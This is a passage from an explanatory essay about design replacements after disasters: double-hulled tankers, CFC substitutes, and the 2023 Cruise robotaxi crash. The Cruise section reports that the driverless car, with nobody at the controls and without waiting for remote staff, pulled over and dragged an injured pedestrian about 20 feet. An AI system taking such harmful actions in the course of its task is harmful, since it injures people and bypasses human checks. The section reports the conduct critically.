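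By then, operators had plenty of experience with double bottoms and double hulls. About 79% of the world's larger tankers had a single skin, but 40 tankers in the US fleet, nearly one in six, had a double bottom or a full double hull. According to the National Research Council, these ships had more than 500 years of combined service and 27 reported groundings, none of which caused major damage or pollution. A separate Coast Guard review counted 54 groundings of double-bottomed tankers in US waters between 1977 and 1987, none of which caused pollution.

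About 9% of tanker accidents overall caused pollution. If each of the 54 groundings of double-bottomed ships had carried the same risk, the chance that none caused pollution would have been 0.91⁵⁴, or less than 1%. The comparison is rough, since the 9% figure includes collisions and most of the double-bottomed ships were small. But supporters of the PIUS reactor could not have offered any comparable evidence.

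Congress had been trying to pass a comprehensive oil-spill law for fourteen years, since House committees began hearings on one in 1975. The House had passed a bill in five Congresses and the Senate had passed one twice, but the two chambers had not agreed on a final version. These bills were about who should pay for spills. Lawmakers disagreed over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether the country should join international compensation agreements.

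### How the Oil Pollution Act passed

After the Exxon Valdez spill, the House passed a bill by 375 votes to 5 on November 9, 1989, and the Senate passed its own version ten days later, according to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The Senate's version did not require double hulls. The conference committee that had to reconcile the two bills did not meet until April 1990.

The Oil & Gas Journal's *Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* reports that oil lobbyists thought the delay was working in their favor. Opponents of a new policy can often win by waiting, as Birkland observed, but this time tankers kept having accidents. In June 1990 the Norwegian tanker Mega Borg caught fire off Galveston. The Texas Observer (1990) reported that about four million gallons of oil had poured into the Gulf of Mexico while lawmakers argued over double hulls and state liability laws. The fire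 began in the ship's pump room, so a second hull would probably have made little difference, but the accident still increased the pressure to pass the bill.

Senators on the committee then proposed double hulls for new tankers and a schedule for retiring old ones, and President George H. W. Bush's administration endorsed the plan. MarineLink's *Conferees Agree On Scheduling Of Tanker Double-Hull Phase-In* reports that the committee adopted it unanimously. The final bill passed the Senate 99 to 0 and the House 360 to 0. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on August 18, 1990, almost 17 months after the spill.

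The shipowners still did not favor double hulls. That June, the International Association of Independent Tanker Owners had presented a survey of its members on ten ways to reduce spills, and full double hulls came last, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *API Conference Highlights Tanker Designs, Spill Plans* (1990).

Supporters of the rule argued that a double hull would have made this spill smaller. The Coast Guard had estimated a reduction of up to 60%, and the state's Oil Spill Commission repeated that figure in its final report. Burman gives the range as 25% to 60%, so between 4.4 and 8.3 million gallons would still have spilled.

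Supporters of double hulls were therefore lucky that the Exxon Valdez did not have one. A columnist for MarineLink points out that a double bottom would not have prevented a terrible spill, and opponents could then have cited the spill as proof that double bottoms don't work. Fort St. Vrain hurt the reputation of gas-cooled reactors in a similar way.

### The replacement rule

Section 4115 of the act required new tankers carrying oil in US waters to have double hulls if they were ordered after June 30, 1990, or delivered after January 1, 1994. Existing single-hulled tankers had to stop carrying oil there by dates that depended on their age and size. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) reprints the schedule, and the table shows three of its annual steps. Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume.

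| Gross tonnage | Age limit from 1995 | From 2000 | From 2005 | All single hulls out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 15,000 | 40 years | 35 years | 25 years | 2010 |
| 15,000 to 30,000 | 40 years | 30 years | 25 years | 2010 |
| 30,000 or more | 28 years | 23 years | 23 years | 2010 |

Ships with a double bottom or double sides got five more years at each step, and their final deadline was January 1, 2015. The schedule also gave newer ships more time. A large single-hulled tanker delivered at the end of 1986, as the Exxon Valdez was, could have kept working until the end of 2009.

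Until 2015, exemptions also let single-hulled tankers unload at a deepwater port off Louisiana or transfer their oil to smaller ships more than 60 miles from shore. The 1998 review by the National Academies found that these exemptions had almost nullified the age limits for the largest tankers, because an international rule also let owners keep such ships in service until they were 30.

Congress left little room for other designs. A vessel of less than 5,000 gross tons could use another double containment system if the government judged it as effective as a double hull. For larger ships, the act only required the Secretary of Transportation to study whether other measures would protect the sea equally well and to report back. Approving one would have required a new law, which Congress never passed.

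### The Erika, the Prestige and the international deadlines

The National Academies describe the American rule as a major departure from previous practice, since countries had mostly developed tanker standards together through the IMO. But the United States was too large a market for tanker owners to ignore, because more than a third of the oil shipped by sea passed through its waters. Over 80% of the tankers visiting its main ports flew foreign flags. An owner who ordered a single-hulled ship after 1990 would give up that market.

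In November 1990 the United States asked the IMO to make double hulls an international requirement. The IMO's standards, adopted in March 1992, required new tankers to have a double hull or an approved alternative and existing tankers to retire by age 30, so the last single hulls would leave service by 2023. Shipyards were already building double-hulled tankers. *Double Hull Update* (Popko and Shapiro, 1992) reports that Samsung had delivered the first of four to the oil company Conoco.

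Two European disasters brought the deadline forward. In December 1999 the Erika, a 24-year-old single-hulled tanker, broke in two in a storm off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. The IMO responded in 2001 by moving the end date for most single-hulled tankers to 2015. In November 2002 a storm off northwestern Spain damaged the hull of the 26-year-old Prestige. The authorities sent it away from the coast, and it broke up and sank six days later. More than 60,000 tons of heavy fuel oil escaped. The Senate Commerce Committee noted at a hearing that Spain and France then acted unilaterally against single-hulled tankers and that the European Commission adopted a faster phase-out. In December 2003 the IMO moved its main deadline to 2010, but governments could let some ships continue until 2015.

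Both ships were old and structurally weak, and neither had hit a rock or another vessel. A second hull on a badly maintained ship might have failed in the same weather. Retiring tankers earlier was a reasonable response because it addressed their age. But governments could act so quickly because they had already agreed on the replacement design and only had to change the dates.

### How much double hulls reduced spills

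Researchers estimated the effect of double hulls from data on pollution incidents that the Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008. They used tobit regression, which suits data with many values at or near zero. Double hulls reduced the average spill by 62% in tanker accidents and by 20% in accidents involving tank barges, which tugs pull or push because they have no engines.

This is good evidence about what happens after an accident, but it cannot show whether double-hulled ships have fewer accidents. The double-hulled ships were also newer, and better maintenance could account for some of the difference. Double hulls have had clear successes in individual cases. In 2009 the tanker SKS Satilla struck a sunken rig off the US Gulf Coast and spilled no oil, although NOAA's *A Final Farewell to Oil Tankers with Single Hulls* (2014) shows the ship in dry dock with a huge gash in its side.

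A National Academies committee used engineering calculations to estimate how much oil 27 actual tankers and nine barges would each lose in a range of possible collisions and groundings. It concluded that a well-designed double-hulled vessel would lose significantly less oil than a single-hulled one.

However, some cheaper designs complied with the rules but performed badly. Their cargo tanks ran the full width of the ship with no wall down the middle. They lost about twice as much oil on average as double-hulled ships with such a wall, and in the most extreme accidents they did worse than single-hulled tankers. Some could also become unstable while loading or unloading. More than half of the small and medium-sized double-hulled tankers then in service had this layout. Congress had required a second hull without specifying how well the ship had to perform, and the committee asked the Coast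 Guard to set proper design standards.

Double hulls also cannot explain the first large improvement after the act. Tankers and barges spilled less oil in US waters from 1991 to 1995 than in earlier five-year periods, and no single spill exceeded a million gallons. But the first compulsory retirements came only in 1995, and only 10% of the world's tankers had double hulls in 1994, up from 4% in 1990. The National Academies concluded that the hull rule could not have had a significant impact in those years. They credited owners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost, stricter inspections by ports and customers, and the act's new liability provisions.

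Those provisions raised the normal limit on a shipowner's liability for cleanup from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the limit rose from $15 million to $120 million, and it did not apply if the owner had been grossly negligent. Other owners could also see that Exxon had spent more than $2 billion cleaning up in Alaska. Some major oil companies left the tanker business, largely to avoid this exposure. In 2010 the Congressional Research Service likewise described stronger liability as a greater deterrent to spills.

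Better liability rules and inspections, which would count as a patch rather than a new design, apparently reduced spills before double hulls could. Radar, traffic control and crew training had also improved, and the number of major tanker spills had already fallen during the 1980s. Double hulls added protection for the accidents that still happened. The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council, which monitors the oil industry in the area of the Exxon Valdez spill, finds that a double hull reduces the size of a spill after an accident but does not by itself prevent the accident.

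### Cost, corrosion and rival designs

According to the National Academies, a double-hulled tanker cost 9% to 17% more to build than a single-hulled one and 5% to 13% more to operate and maintain. Replacing the world's 3,000 or so single-hulled tankers and running the new ships for 20 years would cost about $30 billion more than doing the same with single hulls. This came to only 10 cents per barrel of oil, or at most about 1% of the delivered price. The added cost was higher for ships trading between American ports, since the law required owners to buy them from expensive American shipyards.

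Corrosion was a more technical worry. Crude oil leaves a residue that protects the steel in cargo tanks, but the ballast spaces of a double hull hold seawater and have a large surface area. Engineers had also started using thinner steel as they refined their designs. In an example from the National Academies, unprotected steel loses half a millimeter a year, so after ten years a 35-millimeter plate has lost 14% of its thickness and a 20-millimeter plate 25%. Owners of double-hulled ships therefore have to maintain the coatings carefully, and inspectors have more narrow spaces to check.

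The most serious objection was that Congress had chosen the wrong design, or at least had chosen too early. Some engineers preferred a tanker with a horizontal deck halfway up its cargo tanks. In the earlier example, the oil below such a deck would be only 10 meters deep. At a hole in the bottom, it would press down with 8.8 tons per square meter while the sea pressed up with 16.4, so water would push in and hold most of the oil in place. A cheaper option, which the independent owners ranked first, was to fill an ordinary tank only to the level at which the two pressures balance, 18.6 meters in the example.

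William Gray, the president of the shipping company Skaarup Oil, favored the mid-deck design. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations* quotes his joke that the double hull was the choice of the "535 naval architects in the U.S. Congress". The IMO accepted mid-deck ships as an alternative in 1992, but they could not carry oil to the United States, so owners had little reason to order them.

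The evidence did not show that Congress had chosen badly, though Gray had a point about the process. The National Research Council compared 17 designs in 1991 and found that none was best in every kind of accident. The council considered the double hull among the best values for money, the Oil & Gas Journal reported. The mid-deck design looked good in severe groundings, while a double hull could prevent spills entirely in minor ones. Only the double hull had been in service for years. A rule based on how much oil a ship would lose could have kept competition between designs open, but it would have been harder to write and enforce in 1990.

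### Why hulls were easier to replace

The switch to double hulls was a modest design replacement, although someone could call it a patch because a double-hulled tanker is still a tanker. Most owners of single-hulled tankers had no practical way to add a second hull, so they had to sell or scrap the ships and buy different ones. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, utilities fitted new parts to their reactors and kept running them.

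The switch was much easier because the design change was small. The same shipyards could build double hulls with the same steel and welding equipment. The new tankers carried the same oil between the same ports, and operators told the National Academies that crews could run them safely with some extra work and attention. An oil company that chartered a double-hulled ship hardly had to change anything, whereas airlines that wanted to leave the 737 had to retrain their pilots and wait years for an Airbus.

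Owners also faced the same deadlines, so a company that bought safer ships did not have to compete indefinitely with rivals using cheaper ones. Many owners needed new ships anyway, because much of the fleet dated from a building boom in the mid-1970s and was nearing the end of its working life when the phase-out began in 1995.

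## The ozone hole and the replacement of CFCs

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. At the time, no company was selling a finished substitute for some of the main uses, whereas Congress could require double hulls because shipyards had been building them for years. The treaty has since ended nearly all production of CFCs. Researchers still disagree about whether chemical companies had substitutes ready before governments acted or developed them in response.

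### What CFCs did and how they destroy ozone

CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors identified them as replacements for poisonous or flammable refrigerants. A refrigerator cools food by evaporating a liquid inside the cabinet, which absorbs heat, and condensing the vapor outside, which releases it. CFCs evaporated at convenient temperatures for this. Manufacturers later used them to propel hairspray out of cans, blow the bubbles in plastic foam and clean circuit boards. By the mid-1970s the American company DuPont owned nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

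In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that the stability of CFCs made them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon loses it, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, so a thinner layer would let more reach the ground.

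### Aerosol bans and a stalled campaign

Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in cosmetic sprays, which then accounted for about half of the damage to the ozone layer. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how quickly American companies responded. SC Johnson dropped CFCs in 1975 and advertised the fact, and almost every competitor had followed by the time federal agencies banned nonessential aerosol uses in 1978. Hydrocarbon propellants, pumps and roll-on sticks already worked and were cheaper. Canada and Sweden also passed bans, but most of Europe did not.

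In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on the remaining uses of CFCs, such as refrigeration. By then the public had lost interest, partly because CFC spray cans were gone. Kingdon thought one way policy windows close is that people believe they have already dealt with the problem. The Reagan administration was also hostile to new regulation, and the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. The proposal stalled, and by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the decline in aerosols. The Vienna Convention, which 34 countries agreed in March 1985, committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits.

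### Whether the hole produced the treaty

Two months later, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. By 1984 the layer above the British station at Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. No model had predicted this. Satellites had been passing over the hole for years, but their software rejected such low readings as errors.

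The ozone hole meets only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was rare, it revealed a possible future harm, and officials and the public learned of it at about the same time. However, ozone had been declining since the late 1970s, so only the news was sudden. The harm also threatened everyone, rather than a particular community that could organize around it. After the Exxon Valdez spill, people could see the oil and name the ship it came from. The ozone hole was a seasonal change over nearly uninhabited Antarctica, and scientists did not agree on its cause.

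That disagreement lasted until after governments signed the treaty on September 16, 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that might have natural causes. About two weeks after the signing, an expedition to Antarctica announced preliminary results that pointed to chlorine. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs were responsible and found that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe and Asia. Benedick described the treaty as preventive action rather than a response to any harmful event.

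He had helped negotiate the treaty, so he had some reason to credit diplomacy. The hole clearly did affect the politics, though. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, because the image of it drew attention that a declining trend could not have. In 1986 environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and one of their lawyers warned of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". But public alarm seems to have been modest. *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, an essay for Dialogue Earth by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., cites an American poll taken just after the signing, in which ozone depletion ranked 14th among 28 environmental problems.

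The discovery of the ozone hole probably made governments act sooner and accept larger cuts, but it was not the only cause of the treaty. The Vienna Convention had created a framework for a treaty before the British paper appeared, although formal talks on limits began only in late 1986. The treaty also did not depend on an agreed explanation of the hole. The findings of 1987 and 1988 had a more direct effect than the discovery, because they gave governments a reason to turn a partial cut into a complete phase-out.

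### DuPont's search for substitutes

DuPont began looking for alternatives to CFCs in the mid-1970s. Chemists knew which kinds of molecules to try, since one similar to a CFC but with less chlorine, or none, would probably behave like a CFC and do less damage to ozone. The candidates were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which contain some chlorine, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain none. DuPont identified HFC-134a as a possible refrigerant in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

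In a reply published by Grist (2011), Edward Parson, a legal scholar who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, says DuPont reported in 1979 that substitutes for CFCs were possible in principle but that each had serious problems. They would cost at least twice as much as CFCs, and any of them would take ten years to develop. When the threat of wider regulation receded, he writes, DuPont and the other producers stopped their research within about a year. Customers would not pay more for a new chemical while the old one was legal.

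The threat of regulation returned in 1986, and that September DuPont announced that it supported an international limit on CFC emissions. It said it could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years with the necessary incentives, which neither the market nor regulation had provided. Its previous estimate had been ten years, and it had done almost no research in between. DuPont probably shortened the estimate more because it expected governments to act than because the chemistry had advanced.

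DuPont also had commercial reasons to change sides. The American aerosol ban had left producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had barely kept up with inflation for a decade. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times as much, and fewer companies could make them. Most customers could afford the increase. CFCs cost about $1.50 a kilogram, so a tenfold price increase would add less than $3.50 to the cost of a refrigerator that needed a quarter of a kilogram. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could give them up without risking its future.

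But DuPont wanted a gradual transition over 20 to 30 years. Parson recalls that American producers "screamed bloody murder" when negotiators moved from a freeze to a 50% cut. DuPont eventually supported the treaty, partly because it feared stricter rules at home.

In March 1988, less than a week after the international panel confirmed the damage, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It still had no proven replacement for its main refrigerants. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that HFC-134a faced at least five more years of safety tests, and a DuPont manager said of it that "there aren't any guarantees". A promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. According to ACHR News, DuPont sold its first HFC refrigerants in 1991, about when its 1986 estimate had implied it would.

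### Whether substitutes or regulation came first

Pielke (2012), in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion*, argues that innovation preceded the treaty and made it politically possible. He points to DuPont's early work on HFC-134a and to more than 20 patent applications it filed around the time of the signing. The blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011) quotes a former lobbyist for the car-parts industry who supports this argument. The lobbyist recalls that before the Senate voted on the treaty, his industry knew that substitutes existed, would cost more and would probably work slightly less well. He did not believe senators would have voted unanimously to put refrigeration at risk.

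Parson replies that the advances that proved the substitutes workable all came after governments had decided on the 50% cut, and that companies pursued those advances because of the cut. Before a known molecule can replace a CFC, a producer must find an affordable way to make it, test it for toxicity over several years and build a factory, while customers redesign compressors and find lubricants that work with it. In 1987 most of this was still to be done for HFC-134a.

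Some people have claimed that DuPont had already made a breakthrough and was hiding it. Parson traces this story to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. Maxwell appears to have co-written that article. But his later study with Briscoe, which used DuPont officials as sources, describes the company's progress before 1986 as limited.

*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested both accounts by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 potential substitutes. Before the treaty, each substitute appeared in an average of 5.4 patents a year, with no upward trend. Dugoua compared the substitutes with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, and estimated that each substitute gained about 21 patents a year from 1988 to 1992, an increase of almost 400%. A second method, which treated the substitutes as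 a group, gave an increase of about 135%. Applications rose gradually after the treaty, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market. In addition, 87% of the firms that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before.

This is strong evidence against a secret breakthrough and good evidence that most of the work came later. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the treaty alone, because the estimate also includes the effects of the 1988 scientific findings and the stricter limits that followed. Patents also cannot show what senators believed when they voted.

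Much of the disagreement disappears when the main uses are considered separately.

| Use of CFCs | Position in 1987 | What companies adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Cheaper alternatives had been on sale for a decade | Hydrocarbon propellants, pumps and sticks |
| Foam food packaging | HCFC-22 was in large-scale production but lacked approval for this use | HCFC-22 at first, then hydrocarbons |
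| Cleaning electronics | Manufacturers relied on CFC-113 | Water-based cleaning, and soldering that needs no cleaning |
| Car air conditioning | HFC-134a was not in commercial production | HFC-134a |

Pielke's account fits spray cans, where companies had alternatives before anyone banned CFCs. In 1987, cosmetic and convenience aerosols still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they did, so ending that use would have achieved about two-thirds of a 50% worldwide cut without any new chemical. Parson's account fits car air conditioning, particularly in the United States, which had already made the easy cuts in spray cans.

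The political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Pielke quotes, described a chicken-and-egg problem. Companies would not develop substitutes without regulation, but many people also believed that "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation". A credible promise seems to have been enough. Negotiators needed the largest producer to say that it could make a substitute in about five years, but they did not need a finished product.

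### How the treaty worked

Governments at first agreed only to halve CFC use by the late 1990s and to review the limits as evidence came in. In London in 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they added HCFCs to the controlled chemicals. The treaty eventually covered more than 90 chemicals, up from eight. Dugoua argues that each round of cuts made the next one easier, because companies had to find cheaper ways to comply, which let governments ask for more.

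Trade restrictions made it costly to stay out of the treaty. Members limited trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined and threatened to ban imports of goods those countries made with CFCs. A country outside the treaty could keep building refrigerators with cheap CFCs, but it might not be able to export them to members. Companies in member countries therefore had less reason to fear that foreign rivals would undercut them. Tanker owners had similar protection because they all faced the same deadlines for double hulls.

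In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology), Parson gives much of the credit to the treaty's panels of technical experts. Two major American studies in 1979 had concluded that the country could cut CFC use by at most 25% or 50%, regardless of cost. Independent researchers could not refute the industry's claims because the people who knew the technology worked for the industry. After 1987, companies that used CFCs had to reduce their use, so they had a reason to send their best engineers to the panels. Each working group dealt with one kind of use, such as solvents or foams, and included people from competing firms who could challenge one another's claims. The organizers excluded CFC producers from the first assessment because negotiators distrusted them. The panels repeatedly found that countries could make larger cuts sooner, and they were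 usually right.

Developing countries had used few CFCs and did not want to pay for a problem that others had caused. In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of switching in developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009.

### What replaced CFCs

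Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 countries had phased out 99% of the chemicals the treaty was meant to eliminate. They expect chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, which are already declining, to return to pre-1980 levels around the middle of the century. Compliance has not been perfect. Emissions of CFC-11 rose unexpectedly after 2012, which pointed to unreported production.

Users often replaced CFCs with something other than the chemicals DuPont had prepared. Only about 15% of the former uses switched to HFCs or similar chemicals. In the rest, people changed the process, contained and reused the chemicals they had, or gave up the product. Rather than wait for a new solvent from DuPont, AT&T announced one derived from citrus fruit, and other electronics companies redesigned their soldering so that circuit boards no longer needed cleaning. As a result, DuPont lost the most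 profitable part of its remaining CFC business. The treaty required companies to stop using certain chemicals but did not specify replacements, so it left more room for such solutions than the American rule on double hulls did.

In car air conditioning, by contrast, the main chemical substitute, HFC-134a, succeeded because its buyers committed early. Automakers jointly announced that they would adopt it while it was still awaiting regulatory approval, which gave producers the confidence to invest in factories well before the treaty would have forced them to.

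### Warming and the second replacement

The first substitutes also harmed the environment. HCFCs still destroy some ozone, so environmental groups opposed DuPont's plan to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with them. Congress limited HCFCs in 1990, before some had reached the market. HFCs contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases.

Replacing CFCs still helped the climate, because many CFCs cause more warming than their replacements. A kilogram of CFC-12 causes about 10,200 times as much warming as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, compared with about 1,750 times for HCFC-22, one of the replacements. One study estimated that by 2010 the phase-out was preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, five to six times the reduction target of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force. But HFC use was growing, and in some applications companies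 had adopted HFCs when better alternatives were available.

Governments used the existing treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to correct this. In 2007 they moved up the deadline for ending the use of HCFCs, and in 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, they agreed to phase down HFCs. The HFCs they are now phasing down include HFC-134a, the substitute at the center of the dispute over readiness. Manufacturers have begun to replace some HFCs with hydrofluoroolefins, which are also fluorinated but cause much less warming.

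## The Cruise robotaxi accident

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had just hit. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, the taxi's operator. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the accident, and GM stopped funding the service in December 2024. Cruise's main competitor, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept operating in San Francisco and has since expanded to 15 cities. This was a supplier exit in which the product was an AI system that chose and carried out its own actions with nobody at the controls.

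### What the car did

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyze the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the state, with parts of the engineering analysis blacked out. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two accounts into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). In his timeline, a Nissan with a human driver and an empty Cruise car were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both accelerated toward the far crosswalk, where a woman had begun crossing against the signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

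| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.7 before | The robotaxi's software predicts that she will cross its lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| 4.8 before | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan meet, but the software does not consider that they might collide |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph, and its driver later flees |
| 2.0 before | The software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
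| 0.78 before | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0.25 before | The software sends its first commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 after | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 after | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good, about 20 feet farther on |

Exponent found that the car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. It was traveling at 18.4 mph, or 27 feet per second. If hard braking slows a car at 0.8 g, stopping from that speed takes about 14 feet. That left the software about 7 feet, or a quarter of a second, to react, and it took twice that long. Few human drivers would have done better, though a cautious one might have slowed earlier after seeing a person stranded in the next lane.

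The second movement is much harder to excuse. The software had lost track of the woman, so it classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions, to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". According to Carrier Management (2024), an error about the car's own location also contributed. As it pulled over, the car dragged her at up to 7.7 mph until its software detected that a wheel was slipping. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before driving on. The woman survived with severe injuries.

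Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving, which it could do without their permission. Cruise had a reason to want its cars out of the way quickly. Smart Cities Dive reports that people had complained almost from the start about stranded Cruise vehicles and about cars interfering with emergency services. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design. If so, Cruise's remedy for stranded cars, a common and embarrassing fault, made a rare fault far more dangerous.

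Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The car followed its programming in a situation its designers had not prepared it for. Koopman thinks that the car should have waited for a person to check the scene and that Cruise had removed the human safety drivers from its cars too early.

### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Early news reports had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, so the company's leaders concentrated on correcting that story. Journalists saw a video that ended before the dragging.

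Cruise also met that day with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Cruise employees planned to play the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the agency learned of the second movement from another government body. Quinn Emanuel, however, concluded that Cruise had played the full video, or tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it. The law firm did not interview the regulators, and a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen.

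In a separate meeting, city transport, police and fire officials watched the full video without interruption. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed that it had. But Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive them.

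### Which failure cost Cruise its permits

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe because they might not respond properly when a crash involved a pedestrian, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Either ground was serious enough to justify action, so the order alone cannot show which mattered more.

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman thinks the poor disclosure was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. The DMV's response to an earlier accident is some evidence for this. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and a passenger was hurt, the DMV asked Cruise to cut back its operations but let it keep driving. In October, an intermediary warned Cruise that the DMV was furious because it did not believe it had seen the full video.

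Other evidence suggests that the DMV suspended Cruise's permits because of how the car behaved. On the day of the suspension, Cruise's chief legal officer told a colleague that the DMV's main concern was the vehicle's failure to recognize a person underneath it. The DMV also sent Cruise eight requests to answer before it would consider reinstatement, and only two dealt directly with the company's failure to share complete data. The October accident was also much worse than the one in August, so the DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had been candid.

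Cruise's failure to disclose probably did more damage overall. Within weeks, Cruise updated its software to change how its cars behaved after a collision, but it had no comparable way to get officials to believe its next safety report. The failure to disclose also made the problem specific to Cruise, since the DMV had no reason to think Waymo had withheld anything.

### From suspension to shutdown

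Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled the software in 950 vehicles, issuing an update that made the cars stay put after this kind of crash. In its recall filing, the company estimated that without the update, a similar crash could cause serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, that the company dismissed nine executives, and that it laid off 24% of its staff in December.

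The official penalties were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had put into Cruise since 2016. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorizes paid rides, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine, bringing the total to about $2.1 million.

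Cruise resumed testing with human safety drivers in 2024 and planned to offer rides through Uber. But on December 10, GM announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said running a robotaxi fleet was not the company's core business.

The accident made that decision more likely, because Cruise lost more than a year while Waymo was expanding. But the accident may not have been decisive. Ford and Volkswagen had also grown tired of the expense, and they closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable accident.

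### Waymo's growth

Some officials wanted the response to cover companies other than Cruise. On the day of the suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated the city's call for the state to reverse its approval of unlimited robotaxi expansion. But KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* noted that the DMV's order applied only to Cruise. Waymo kept its permits.

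Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the figure had passed 400,000 a year later. By October 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities. In California alone, it gave 1.53 million rides in September 2026, up 50% in a year, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The state's Public Utilities Commission had approved a further expansion of Waymo's permitted area in August, to 18 counties.

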